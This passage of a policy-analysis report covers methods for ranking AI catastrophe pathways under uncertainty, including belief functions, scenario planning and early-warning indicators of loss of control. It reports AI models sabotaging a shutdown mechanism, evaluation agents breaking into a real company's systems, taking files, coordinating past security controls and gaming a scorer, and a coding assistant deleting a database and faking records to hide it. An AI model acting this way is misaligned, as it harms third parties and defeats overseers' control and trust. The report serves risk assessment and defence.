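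### The mathematics of dark speculation

In the model behind the proposal, catastrophes follow a compound Poisson process, meaning that they occur at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of random size. As in the hospital example, the expected annual loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

Suppose that a familiar failure happens five times a year and costs $1 million each time, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. Suppose also that underwriters expect a $2 billion catastrophe once a century. That adds 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year, for a total of $25 million.

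Analysts who don't speculate systematically may still think of some catastrophes. The model gives them a probability *π* of noticing each one. On average, they understate the expected loss from an imagined catastrophe by:

(1 − *π*) × events per year × average loss per event

If *π* is one quarter, the shortfall is 0.75 × $20 million = $15 million, and these analysts' total is only $10 million. Neither total includes events nobody has imagined.

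The model also gives the variance of the annual loss, which is the number of events per year multiplied by the sum of the squared average loss per event and the variance of individual losses. If the imagined catastrophe always costs exactly $2 billion, the standard deviation is √0.01 × $2 billion, or $200 million. That is ten times the expected annual loss, because most years have no loss and a few have a very large one.

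However, the model doesn't prove that speculation makes estimates more accurate. It measures how far the other analysts' estimates fall below the underwriters' estimates, not below the true losses, and any errors the underwriters make are assumed to average out to zero. If the true expected loss from an imagined event is $1 million and the underwriters estimate $10 million, leaving the event out gives an error of $1 million, while including it gives an error of $9 million. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That is true for finding pathways, but not necessarily for estimating what they would cost.

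They do conclude that overly anxious underwriters could lead a regulator to block a technology without good reason. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to reduce this danger, because underwriters who did not invent a story should find it easier to doubt. This is plausible, but the underwriters still have to read the story. Writing scenarios made predictions less accurate in the earlier experiments, so somebody should test whether reading a vivid one does too.

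Very detailed stories are also hard to assign a probability. The chance of a bomb on one street corner on one morning is almost zero, so an underwriter has to decide which wider group of events the story represents. One underwriter might consider any radioactive bomb in Atlanta and another any such attack in the country, and their probabilities could differ enormously even if they agreed about everything else. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details are sufficient for estimating a story's severity and frequency.

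The model also treats events as independent, whereas the discovery of a new flaw may lead to several attacks in a row. Publishing the stories could give criminals ideas or show a misaligned AI system which of its actions people are prepared to detect. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, but then other analysts could not check or use them.

Deciding when to stop commissioning stories is also hard. In theory, the agency should continue as long as the next story's expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But the agency would have to guess that benefit, because it depends on catastrophes nobody has imagined yet. Judging by the model, early rounds will usually be worth more than later ones, which is a reason to start with a small trial.

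Carpenter and colleagues have not run such a trial, and they say the best way to find out whether the idea is useful is to use it. Researchers could ask writers to describe incidents that might happen within a year, then give the same stories to underwriters who work with the writers and to others who work alone. After a year, they could compare the two groups' forecasts and check how many real incidents the writers had anticipated. This would test the separation of roles on fairly common events but reveal much less about the underwriters' accuracy on catastrophes.

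### What a partial list can still show

Any list leaves out some pathways, so sound estimates will usually add up to less than the total risk. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought many current methods might therefore give only a lower bound. Such a bound can help people compare pathways or find the ones that contribute most, but it can't show that a system is safe enough.

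Suppose an official lists pathway A, with an expected loss of $8 million, and pathway B, with an expected loss of $3 million, but overlooks pathway C, with an expected loss of $20 million. The listed total is $11 million, but the true total is $31 million. If the highest acceptable loss is $15 million, the official will wrongly conclude that the system is within the limit. The ranking of A above B is still correct, but an official who can prepare for only two pathways will choose those two and miss the worst one.

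Omissions within the listed pathways can also affect the comparison between them. If the official's figures for A and B each leave out some routes to harm, A costs at least $8 million and B at least $3 million. To conclude that A is worse, the official needs a reason to think that B's missing routes add less than $5 million. Investigators can probably list most of the routes for fraudulent emails, but the estimate for the pathogen could be much further below the true figure.

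## Can pathways be ranked without probabilities?

Analysts can rank some pathways without assigning probabilities, when the evidence puts one above another regardless of the missing facts. More often, the evidence doesn't settle the order, and officials need either a rule for choosing under ignorance or a way to choose measures without first ranking the pathways. These alternatives avoid some invented numbers, but most of them depend on an assumption that serves the same purpose as a probability.

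### Chance and ignorance

Someone who throws an ordinary die knows what is on all six faces but not which one will come up. Risk analysts call this aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. If some of the faces are hidden, there is also epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. Looking at the hidden faces would remove the ignorance but not the chance.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk is mostly ignorance, which a single probability expresses badly. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and test results provide only some of the missing information. For example, there is evidence that deceptive AI models keep up the deception 85% of the time, but this doesn't show when a model in ordinary use would start to deceive people, or how society would respond.

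In Lohn's main example, three faces of a die are hidden. Of the three visible faces, one has a star and two are blank. At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6. At most four faces have stars, because two are blank, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. Someone who had to give a probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. But a listener who hears only "1/3" can't tell that half of the die is unknown.

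### Belief and plausibility

The figures of 1/6 and 4/6 come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives the formal definitions. The analyst lists the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which is true, and distributes a total of 1, called mass, among sets of answers. Mass on a set with several answers stands for evidence that the truth is somewhere in that set, without favouring any of its members. For a hypothesis *H*:

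belief in *H* = total mass on sets in which every answer makes *H* true

plausibility of *H* = total mass on sets in which at least one answer makes *H* true

Plausibility is also equal to 1 minus the belief that *H* is false. For the die, the masses are:

| Set of answers | Mass | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
| Blank | 2/6 | Two faces are certainly blank |
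| Star or blank | 3/6 | Three faces are hidden |

Only the first row counts towards belief in a star. The first and third rows count towards its plausibility, which is 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6. If nothing were hidden, the third row would be empty, and belief and plausibility would both equal the ordinary probability.

The theory is useful when a source may be worthless. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of a crime. Belief in the person's guilt is 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is ignorance. Belief in their innocence is 0, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence of innocence.

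Ignorance on this scale can make a ranking meaningless. A pathway that nobody has studied has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, so it ranks last by belief and first by plausibility. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate stronger policies. Those numbers would be a poor reason to act, since any danger that researchers had neglected, real or imaginary, would have them too.

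The official could turn each pair of figures into one probability, but different methods give different results. Lohn divides the evidence for a hypothesis by all the evidence for or against it, which gives 1/3 for the star. Denœux describes a method that divides the mass on each set equally among its members, which gives 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12. Another method makes probabilities proportional to plausibilities and gives 4/9.

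The choice between these methods can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a little-studied pathway has 0.001 of evidence for it, 0.003 against it and 0.996 of ignorance, while a well-understood pathway has a probability of 0.30. Lohn's formula gives the little-studied pathway a probability of 0.25, so it ranks second. If the official splits the ignorance equally between for and against, the probability rises to about 0.50 and the pathway ranks first.

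Lohn uses the same formula to suggest that people who disagree about AI catastrophe may disagree about less than they think. In the adversarial collaboration on existential risk, the worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at about 0.1%. Both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The worried group would then have assigned 0.0015 to evidence against catastrophe and 0.998 to ignorance, while the sceptics would have assigned 0.4995 and 0.5. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked either group how much it thought it didn't know. The 25% would also be very sensitive to small changes in evidence. If the worried group's belief rose from 0.0005 to 0.0015, its probability would jump to 50%, although 99.7% of the mass would still be ignorance.

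### Combining experts who disagree

Evidence theory has no agreed way to combine conflicting evidence. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will happen, and certain to degree 85% and 80% that it won't. Multiplying their figures gives:

Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

Both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

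Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and divides the rest by 0.71, so belief and plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule treats the contradiction as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32. If an equally severe pathway had a known probability of 0.10, the catastrophe would rank below it under Dempster's rule, but Yager's rule would not determine which ranks higher.

The result depends even more on what the experts meant than on the choice of rule. Suppose they had some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, so the remaining 85% and 80% were ignorance. Both rules would then give a belief of 0.32, nearly eight times as high as 0.042, and the catastrophe would rank first. An official who had asked only "how certain are you?" could not tell which result to use.

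Lohn also accepts that combining evidence can produce paradoxes, and cites Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). Suppose one investigator of an AI incident is 99% sure that the cause was a training fault and gives 1% to a faulty tool. A second is 99% sure that it was a hidden instruction and also gives 1% to a faulty tool. The tool is the only cause both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it 100%, although both investigators thought it very unlikely. Bayes' rule has the same problem if the investigators' opinions are treated as independent evidence, because each has ruled out the other's explanation. If each had given the other's explanation a probability of 0.1%, the combined figure for the faulty tool would be about 5%.

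Both combination rules also assume that the sources are independent. In a variant of Lohn's example, the experts are less reliable and their beliefs in a catastrophe are 0.045 and 0.06. If they have separate evidence, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.078, which is higher than either. If their beliefs come from the same articles, as is often the case for experts on AI risk, a method called logarithmic pooling is more suitable and gives 0.052.

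### Comparing ranges

The official can avoid some of these problems by keeping a range for each pathway and checking whether the ranges are enough to rank them. Suppose that next year pathway A has a probability of 0.01 to 0.30 and pathway B has a probability of 0.05 to 0.10, and that either would cause a loss of 100. The expected loss is then 1 to 30 for A and 5 to 10 for B.

Denœux describes two tests for comparing ranges. In the stricter one, interval dominance, a pathway ranks above another only if its lower bound is at least as high as the other's upper bound. Interval bound dominance requires only that the pathway's lower and upper bounds each be at least as high as the other's. Neither test ranks A against B, because B has the higher lower bound and A has the higher upper bound. The official should leave them unranked unless there is a further reason to put one first.

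The weaker test ranks more pairs but can be wrong. If pathway C has a probability between 0.02 and 0.06, B ranks above it because both of B's bounds are higher, but C's actual probability could be 0.06 and B's 0.05. The stricter test avoids this error but often ranks no pairs at all, as in Denœux's example comparing four company stocks.

Ranges also omit any link between pathways. Suppose pathway D's probability is between 0.02 and 0.20, depending on how capable AI models become, and pathway E's is always half of D's. Their ranges overlap from 0.02 to 0.10, so the stricter test can't separate them, even though D is certainly more likely. An official who knows about such a link should compare the pathways at each level of capability before turning the results into ranges.

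### Rules for choosing under ignorance

Suppose the official can fully prevent either A or B, but not both. Minimax regret is a rule for making this choice without judging which values in the ranges are more likely. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the official could have had, given the true probabilities. The official finds the greatest possible regret for each choice and picks the choice with the smallest.

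| Choice | Worst case for that choice | Expected loss that remains | Expected loss after the other choice | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent A | A is at 0.01 and B at 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Prevent B | A is at 0.30 and B at 0.05 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

The official who follows the rule prevents A, because 9 is less than 25. But the rule doesn't take into account where each probability is likely to lie within its range. Suppose there is a 95% chance that A's probability is 0.01 and a 5% chance that it is 0.30. A's average probability is then about 0.025, which is below the lowest value for B. Preventing B would be better on average, but an official using minimax regret would still prevent A.

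In a simple case like this one, minimax regret also works much like a ranking by probability. When two pathways are equally harmful and their probabilities can vary independently within their ranges, the rule always favours the one with the higher midpoint. Here the midpoints are 0.155 for A and 0.075 for B, so the official would have made the same choice by treating them as probabilities. Lowering the top of A's range from 0.30 to 0.13 would reduce its midpoint to 0.07 and switch the choice to B. The result therefore depends on the most extreme estimate that anyone insists on including.

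Adding a bad option can change which of the others comes first. In Denœux's stock example, the investor considers three economic scenarios. The greatest regret is 26 for one stock and 27 for another, so the first is the better choice. Then a new stock becomes available that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the other two. Its greatest regret is 49, so nobody using the rule would buy it. But it raises the best payoff in that scenario from 96 to 100, which increases the first stock's greatest regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27. The investor should now buy the second. Similarly, an official might switch from one safety measure to another because a colleague proposed a third that neither of them wanted.

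Other rules have different weaknesses. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the two ends of each range. A ranks above B if the higher end gets more than one-sixth of the weight, so the order depends on how pessimistic the official decides to be. Giving every scenario equal weight avoids that decision, but then the answer depends on how somebody divided the scenarios. In an example from Denœux, splitting one economic scenario into versions with and without life on Mars changes which stock an investor should buy.

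Denœux applies five standard rules to the same four stocks, and each stock comes first under at least one of them. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz showed that a rule that meets four reasonable conditions and some technical assumptions can depend only on the best and worst outcomes of each choice. This is a good argument for Hurwicz's rule when the official knows nothing else. But an official who knows that one end of a range is much less likely than the other should use that information.

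### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and ask which policies would work in each, without ranking the futures by likelihood. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this for British policymakers.

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They identified five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that were both very important and very uncertain, and gave each one two extreme outcomes. This produced 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other and removed the implausible combinations, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

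In its June 2026 update, the office kept its method but rewrote the evidence and all five scenarios. There are now six critical uncertainties: AI capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of adoption, but the office separated them because widespread use of AI need not mean widespread job losses. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

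| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Adoption is limited, and security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely downloadable models nearly match the best, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and allies agree on safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces many workers, and much of the profit goes overseas |
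| Take-Off | Accelerates | AI outperforms experts, and the leading system hides its goals |

The scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, so that officials can add a policy and consider what would change. The office recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In stress testing, they check a policy against all five scenarios. In the third exercise, they consider shocks, such as the failure of a policy they expected to work.

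A stress test could help the official preparing for AI incidents. Suppose one proposed measure is an agreement with the leading developers to test their models before release. The agreement could cover most of the market in Transformation Economy, where a few American companies dominate. It would miss many models in Open Frontier, and a system that hides its goals might pass the tests in Take-Off. Another measure is for hospitals to keep offline copies of their records and practise working without a network. That would be useful in all five scenarios, so the official could adopt it without deciding which is most likely. But the stress test would not show whether protecting hospitals matters more than preventing a pathogen.

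The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of the project, but the results still depend on judgements about likelihood, such as which combinations are implausible enough to remove. The office also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which makes the Open Frontier scenario less likely. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed that advanced AI would exist and used only the last three scenarios. That may have been sensible, but any resulting plan was not tested against slower progress. The office says that departments have used its scenarios widely. Its account of the health department's project describes the method but does not mention any policy that changed as a result.

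With more uncertainties, planners need computers or further judgements to select scenarios. Kilian and colleagues' 14 uncertainties had 47 possible values between them, which made more than 15 million combinations, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI. Kilian and colleagues used experts' forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so the selection depended on likelihoods.

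Robust decision making is a more computational version of the same approach. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes how analysts use it to test strategies against a very large number of futures and find the conditions in which each strategy fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends it for advanced AI because when policies rely on an accurate forecast, people tend either to disagree about the forecast and do nothing, or to agree on one that turns out to be wrong. The method is good at finding weak points in a plan. But an analyst who then chooses the strategy that succeeds in the largest share of simulated futures is giving each future equal weight, so the choice again depends on how somebody generated them.

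### The case for using probabilities anyway

Few strategies work in every scenario, and Convergence Analysis accepts that when none does, somebody has to judge which scenarios are more likely. People who favour probabilities think almost every decision requires this judgment. If A and B would do equal damage and cost the same to prevent, an official who prevents A acts as if A were at least as likely as B. An official who won't spend 2 to prevent a loss of 100 acts as if its probability were no more than 2%. Leaving the number unstated only makes it harder to challenge. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this argument a formal basis, arguing that a rational person will always choose as if maximising expected benefit under some set of probabilities.

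Another argument is that people whose numbers break the rules of probability can accept bets that are certain to lose them money. Suppose someone treats belief as a fair price for tickets on Lohn's die, each of which pays £1 if it wins. They would sell a ticket on a star for 17p and a ticket on a blank for 33p, collecting 50p but paying out £1 whatever came up. They could avoid this by buying only at the price set by belief and selling only at the price set by plausibility, which is 67p for a star and 83p for a blank. But they would then have to refuse every trade on a star between 17p and 67p. An official can't refuse to choose in the way a gambler can refuse a bet, because leaving the money unspent also has consequences.

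Precise forecasts are also easier to check. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 5% chance, and 20 of them happen. The forecasts were clearly too low, and the forecaster can learn from that. Somebody who had said "between 1% and 30%" for each event would have looked equally right whether 2 or 28 had happened. The usual scoring rules require a single number, so the two forecasters can't be compared unless somebody picks a point in the range. A range can still be shown to be wrong, since 45 events would have meant that this one was too low, but the wider it is, the less anyone can learn from it. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad, and that forecast was useful afterwards because it was precise enough to look badly wrong.

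These are strong arguments against refusing to give any numbers, but consistent numbers can still be wrong, and nobody can check forecasts of rare catastrophes in time. Some researchers also reject Savage's requirements.

### What a single number can hide

A precise probability can conceal how little somebody knows, and this can matter for what they should do next. Suppose that A's probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.30, while B's is known to be 0.075. A's average is 0.155, so the official should prevent A, which leaves an expected loss of 7.5 from B. Now suppose that researchers could first find out A's true probability. If it were 0.30, the official would still prevent A. If it were 0.01, the official would prevent B instead and be left with an expected loss of 1. The average with the study is:

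0.5 × 7.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.25

The study is therefore worth up to 3.25. It would be worth nothing if the official already knew that A's probability was exactly 0.155. From a report that gave only "15.5%", the official could not tell which situation applied or whether to pay for research.

A probabilist can deal with this by giving a distribution, such as "an even chance of 0.01 or 0.30", instead of a single figure. Calculating the study's value requires that distribution, which belief and plausibility alone would not supply. Lohn objects that the evidence rarely justifies the distribution's shape. That is often true, but the official can test whether changing the shape changes the ranking, as with any other uncertain estimate.

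The main aim of using belief and plausibility is to communicate risk better. Lohn doesn't claim they are more accurate than probabilities, and they may be less accurate, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong it is against it. This would help even an official who never uses Dempster's rule, because the answers would show whether an expert who says 25% has a lot of evidence on both sides or hardly any on either.

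### What a decision needs

The official needs probabilities for decisions that depend on the amount of risk, such as total spending, reserves and legal limits, and for comparing frequent, mild harms with rare, severe ones. A range of probabilities is often enough. Fully preventing B would save between 5 and 10 in expected loss, so a measure that does this at a cost of 4 is worth buying wherever the probability falls in its range. Fully preventing A at the same cost would save between 1 and 30, so the official would need to know more before deciding.

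Knowing the order of harm is enough when the official has a fixed number of identical resources to assign, such as two teams of investigators for five pathways. The official then only has to know which two pathways are the most harmful, in either order. But if one pathway costs ten times as much to reduce as another, the official also has to know how much more harmful it is before choosing which to fund.

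Some preparations need neither. The offline hospital records are one example, if they are cheap. Plans for what to do after an incident are another. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national security leaders need to be ready to adapt to AI-driven crises whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. They could compare these plans and find the gaps without agreeing on how likely any scenario is.

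Mengesha supports the idea with experiments in which groups had to pay to avoid a climate disaster. When players didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, partly because nobody could count on the others to contribute. A registry might help with that, but a company could file a plan it didn't intend to follow, so Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond and lose it if they fail to act. Probabilities would still matter for some of the details. A hospital can decide who will switch off an AI agent without knowing how likely the agent is to be hijacked, but it needs to know that to decide how many extra staff to pay to be on call every night.

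## How should decision-makers use a ranking?

An official can use a ranking by expected harm to identify which pathway may do the most damage, but not where a limited budget would reduce harm the most. To work that out, the official also needs to know how much of the harm each available measure would prevent and what it would cost.

### Spending where a measure works

Suppose pathway A has an expected harm of 100 and pathway B has 40. One measure would remove 5% of the harm from A, and an equally costly measure would remove 50% of the harm from B. The gains are:

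A: 100 × 0.05 = 5

B: 40 × 0.50 = 20

An official who can afford only one measure should spend the money on B, even though A is two and a half times as harmful. B would still be the better choice after a fairly large error in the ranking, because the measures would be equally good only if A's expected harm were 400 rather than 100. An error in estimating how much harm a measure removes matters just as much. If the measure against A removed 20% of the harm instead of 5%, it would also reduce expected harm by 20. Analysts who spend far more time estimating harm than estimating the effects of the measures are therefore probably dividing their time badly.

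The best choice can change as spending rises. If each payment against pathway B halves the remaining harm, the harm falls from 40 to 20, then 10, then 5. The third payment prevents only 5 more, the same as a first payment against pathway A would. A small budget should therefore go entirely to B, while a larger one should cover both.

A's low return may only mean that nobody has found a good way to reduce its harm yet. If a research project costing the same amount had a one-in-four chance of finding a way to halve the harm from A, its expected gain would be 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, before subtracting the cost of using the method. That is less than the gain from the first payment on B, but more than the gain from the second.

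### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

An official can find measures by splitting a pathway into factors and asking what would change each one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a May 2026 report produced with the Future of Life Institute, uses a formula common in national security: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The definitions below come from the Federation's shorter briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, and the measures apply them to fraudulent emails sent to hospitals.

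| Factor | What it covers | What an official could change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who acts, why, and what they are able to do | Press developers to block accounts that write fraudulent emails |
| Vulnerability | Where technology, staff or institutions can fail | Pay for staff training and better checks on incoming email |
| Consequence | How large, long and far-reaching the harm is | Keep offline copies of records and rehearse working without a network |

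Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Officials can therefore start with the factor that is cheapest to reduce, even if another looks worse.

When two measures reduce different factors of the same expected cost, together they save less than the sum of what each would save alone. In the earlier hospital example, the emails had an expected cost of £3 million a year. Training that prevented a third of the breaches would save £1 million, and offline records that halved the average cost of a breach would save £1.5 million. With both measures, the remaining cost would be £3 million × 2/3 × 1/2 = £1 million, so they would save £2 million rather than £2.5 million.

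The formula can also mislead when attackers choose their targets. Suppose criminals make a total of ten attempts a year on two hospitals, and attempts succeed 20% of the time at one and 2% at the other. If they divide their attempts equally, the expected number of breaches is 1.1 a year. If they learn which hospital is weaker and attack only that one, the number rises to 2. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability would miss this difference.

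Loss of control is harder to divide up. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that threat and vulnerability may be hard to separate, because weak oversight of a powerful system could turn the system itself into the threat. An official can still ask what to change: how developers train the system, how well they monitor and contain it, and how quickly they could restore anything it damaged.

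The briefing says that some of its recommendations reduce one of the three factors and others reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't specify which. Most are easy to classify. Limits on access reduce the threat, rules for deployment reduce vulnerability, and crisis planning reduces the consequences. Better testing mainly reduces uncertainty, as does the proposal that governments track a few early-warning indicators, including how fast AI spreads, how long it can work alone, and how much it contributes to AI research. The Federation of American Scientists wants each indicator tied to a decision, so that officials know in advance what they will do when it changes.

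### Seven indicators of loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, developed a fuller set of indicators for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They adapted a method that US intelligence agencies used during the Cold War to watch for signs of attack, such as a build-up of military equipment. An indicator is a behaviour that analysts decide to watch for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators:

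- Scheming: secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round controls
- Deception: systematically creating false beliefs in people
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, data or help without permission
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing a goal that seemed right in training but was not the intended one
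- Model and behaviour drift: gradually becoming less safe over repeated use and updates

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, all seven have appeared in experiments or in real use. In one experiment they cite, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model. An official who tracks self-preservation should therefore keep the test instructions the same from year to year. Otherwise, a change in wording alone could raise or lower the indicator.

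The indicators feed into a scale of warning levels. "Production" means ordinary use outside research and testing.

| Level | Conditions, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0. Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1. Low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2. Medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3. High | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; and/or indicators becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
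| 4. Severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems able to operate outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5. Emergency | Controls and corrective measures fail and harm occurs at scale; and/or a system pursues misaligned goals with cascading effects |

### Testing the levels on the summer of 2026

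The July attack on Hugging Face could plausibly count as Level 1, 3 or 4, because the scale has no category for a test that harms outsiders. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they broke into a real company's systems.

Counting indicators suggests a higher level. The agents took private files, which is unauthorised resource acquisition, and coordinated to get round security controls, which falls under manipulation. These two indicators are enough for Level 3. Trying to trick the scorer might be a third, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include gaming a specification under goal misgeneralisation. Some agents also falsified records, but apparently to mislead software, and the list defines deception as creating false beliefs in humans. An analyst could count two, three or more indicators, depending on how they read these definitions.

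The agents also operated outside their intended limits and got past the barriers meant to isolate them, which fits the last condition for Level 4. But Verma explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can still reverse the situation. By that standard the attack was Level 3, because OpenAI could still rerun the tests under different conditions and greatly reduce the behaviour.

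Another case from July shows that the semicolons between the conditions for Level 4 are ambiguous. An automated system reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake, which is measurable harm in production. This ordinary moderation failure qualifies as Level 4 if any one condition is enough, but is far below that level if all of them have to hold. The same ambiguity affects an incident in the report itself, in which an AI coding assistant deleted a live database in 2025 and created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and the presence of three indicators in one case is a condition for Level 4.

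The scale also has no numbers for "isolated" or "widespread", no period over which to count incidents, and no rule for moving down a level. It is unclear whether a level describes one system, one developer or the whole world. *AI Loss of Control Risk* takes no position on the current level. Before using the scale, officials should settle these points and decide which conditions are sufficient by themselves. They should also work from the full report, because the Institute for Security and Technology's online summary omits the two-indicator condition for Level 3.

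*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different scale, with three grades based on how severe and persistent a loss of control is. This avoids the question of whether an incident happened in research or production, but it is probably less useful as an early warning, because analysts can judge severity and persistence only once something has gone wrong.

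### False alarms and missed warnings

Even a good indicator produces many false alarms if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI agents, and 10 of them will have a serious incident this year. An indicator appears beforehand at 8 of those 10, but also at 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7.5%, come before a serious incident.

Such an alarm can still be worth acting on. If an incident would cost £10 million and has a 7.5% chance of happening, a response that was certain to prevent it would be worth up to £750,000. A hospital should therefore spend £5,000 checking its agent's logs, but not £1 million on switching the agent off for several months. If a second indicator with the same error rates also appeared, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance of an incident would rise to about 39%, and switching the agent off would be worth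 the £1 million.

A missing alarm can be reassuring, but only if the system isn't hiding the behaviour. In this example, 2 of the 893 hospitals without an alarm will have an incident, a chance of about 0.2%. If the agents concealed the behaviour and the indicator appeared at only 2 of the 10 hospitals that will have an incident, a hospital without an alarm would have about a 0.9% chance, barely lower than the original 1%. This is a serious problem for indicators such as scheming, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

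In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 people who work on national security and found no consensus on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

Some of the evidence on the February list would produce alarms almost constantly. The report treats insecure code written by AI assistants as a sign of goal misgeneralisation, and cites a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. People would expect imperfect tools to write careless code whether or not they were moving towards a loss of control. The finding may be a good reason to check the code, but it is weak evidence about loss of control.

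To change the order of two pathways, officials need an indicator that points to one more than the other. If AI systems become able to work alone for longer, attacks by criminals and escapes by AI agents may both become more likely. That could justify more spending overall without changing the ranking. Similarly, an agent that makes unusual requests for permission may be acting on its own, or a criminal may have hijacked it. A hidden instruction in an email the agent had just read would be evidence of hijacking.

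### What the EU code requires

In the EU, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must by law assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by other means. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

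Developers who sign the code of practice must identify the systemic risks from a model, including some that the code specifies for all signatories, and write scenarios for each risk. They then gather background information such as incident data, run tests on the model, and model and estimate the risk. They continue monitoring after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the next commitment requires developers to set criteria for acceptable risk and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed.

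This leaves developers a lot of discretion. The code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios and level of detail, and developers write and justify their own acceptance criteria. The code also doesn't define the "state of the art" in risk modelling, as Jackson and colleagues noted, so one developer might estimate the annual probability of a cyberattack while another places the same danger in a band called "moderate". An official could not easily tell whose model was more dangerous. Developers must decide whether risks are acceptable but don't have to rank them, so officials who want a ranking will have to build it themselves.

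Two of the code's requirements would help them. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far, and state their assumptions. They must also review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks from one of their models are unacceptable. This applies even if the incident involved a similar model from another company, so the Hugging Face attack may have given several developers a reason for an early review. But developers send their full frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so officials elsewhere may see much less.

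### Funding research and halting a deployment

A ranking can be good enough to allocate research money but too weak to justify halting a deployment. Suppose an official has £1 million for research and thinks there is a 60% chance that pathway A is worse than pathway B. If research on both is equally promising, the official can reasonably fund research on A. If B turns out to be worse, some of the money will have done less good than it could have, but the official can move next year's grant to research on B.

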